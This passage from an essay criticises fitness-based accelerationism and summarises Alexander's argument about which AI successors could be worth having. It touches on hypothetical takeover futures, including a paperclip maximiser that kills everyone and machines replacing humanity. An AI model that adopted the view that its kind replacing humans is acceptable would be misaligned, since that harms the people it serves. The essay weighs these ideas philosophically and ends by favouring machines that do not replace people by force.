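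The strongest version also gives no guidance, because it justifies whichever side wins. It would have justified the survival of smallpox had doctors failed to eradicate it. Likewise, whether humanity allows machines to replace it or bans them, the winning side deserved to win. An accelerationist therefore can't use this standard to argue against regulation, since regulators who succeed also meet it.

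The view can avoid this by naming something more definite, such as the total energy that civilisations use. That standard can guide action, but supporters can then no longer claim to be simply on the side of reality. They are defending one value among others, and it needs support. By this standard, the repeated world would be better than the varied world if it used slightly more energy, whether or not any of the copies was conscious.

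A more moderate argument is that people who ignore fitness will have no influence on the far future. Hanson makes this point when he asks whether civilisation gains from generous acts that leave fewer people inclined to perform them. This gives anyone who loves variety a good practical reason to devote some resources to survival, but as a means to variety rather than as the goal.

### Successors worth having

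If fitness isn't enough, people need some other way to judge what might replace them. Alexander begins *Should The Future Be Human?* with two futures. In one, machines and cyborgs spread through the galaxy with their own politics, monuments, art and philosophy, most of it beyond human understanding, and remember people fondly. In the other, an unconscious paperclip maximiser kills everyone and erases their history so it can use the atoms. Machines defeat humans in both, but he could live with the first. He expects the default outcome to fall somewhere between them.

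He considers consciousness first, because losing it permanently might be a total loss. He thinks any mind clever enough to outcompete people may have to be conscious, which would be lucky, but consciousness may instead belong to only a few ways of processing information. Next, he would want there to be distinct individuals. Millions of copies of a language model already run at the same time, but he isn't sure whether many of them working together would be more like a nation or a hive mind.

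Alexander also hopes for art, science, philosophy and curiosity, and notes that competition is more likely to preserve some of these than others. A machine with almost any goal would have a reason to study physics. But music may be a by-product of how human brains happen to work, and other arts may come mostly from the wish to show off, which a mind with a different sense of self might not have. A designer who ruthlessly optimised a machine for one task could remove all of these without noticing. Alexander's list covers both consciousness and interest, and the traits that make his first future attractive are the ones competition is least likely to preserve.

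Some people hope to avoid the choice by merging with machines. Alexander doubts that this will happen by default, since surgeons could already implant swords and guns in people's arms, but nobody wants them to. Merged minds might also succeed only briefly in a competitive economy before pure machines overtook them, as happened to human-computer teams in chess. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, a grandmaster working with a program could beat a program alone, but now the human adds nothing.

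Even a successor with every trait on the list might have no right to take over. Alexander imagines a fleet of advanced aliens, conscious individuals with hopes of their own, coming to kill everyone and take Earth's resources. Humans find a trick that could stop them, and he bets that even Page would use it. He doesn't think this is prejudice, just as it wasn't racist for Native Americans to want English colonists not to wipe them out. People have rights to life, liberty and property, and aliens who ignored those rights would be less superior than they thought.

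The aliens could also be more interesting than we are, with richer art and far more kinds of mind. We would then have reason to regret defeating them, and perhaps to look for a way to share the galaxy, but hardly a reason to let them kill us. Alexander says he would be most willing to accept replacement by machines that didn't want to replace people by force. He thinks building such machines takes the same kind of work as building machines that people could trust to decide humanity's fate.
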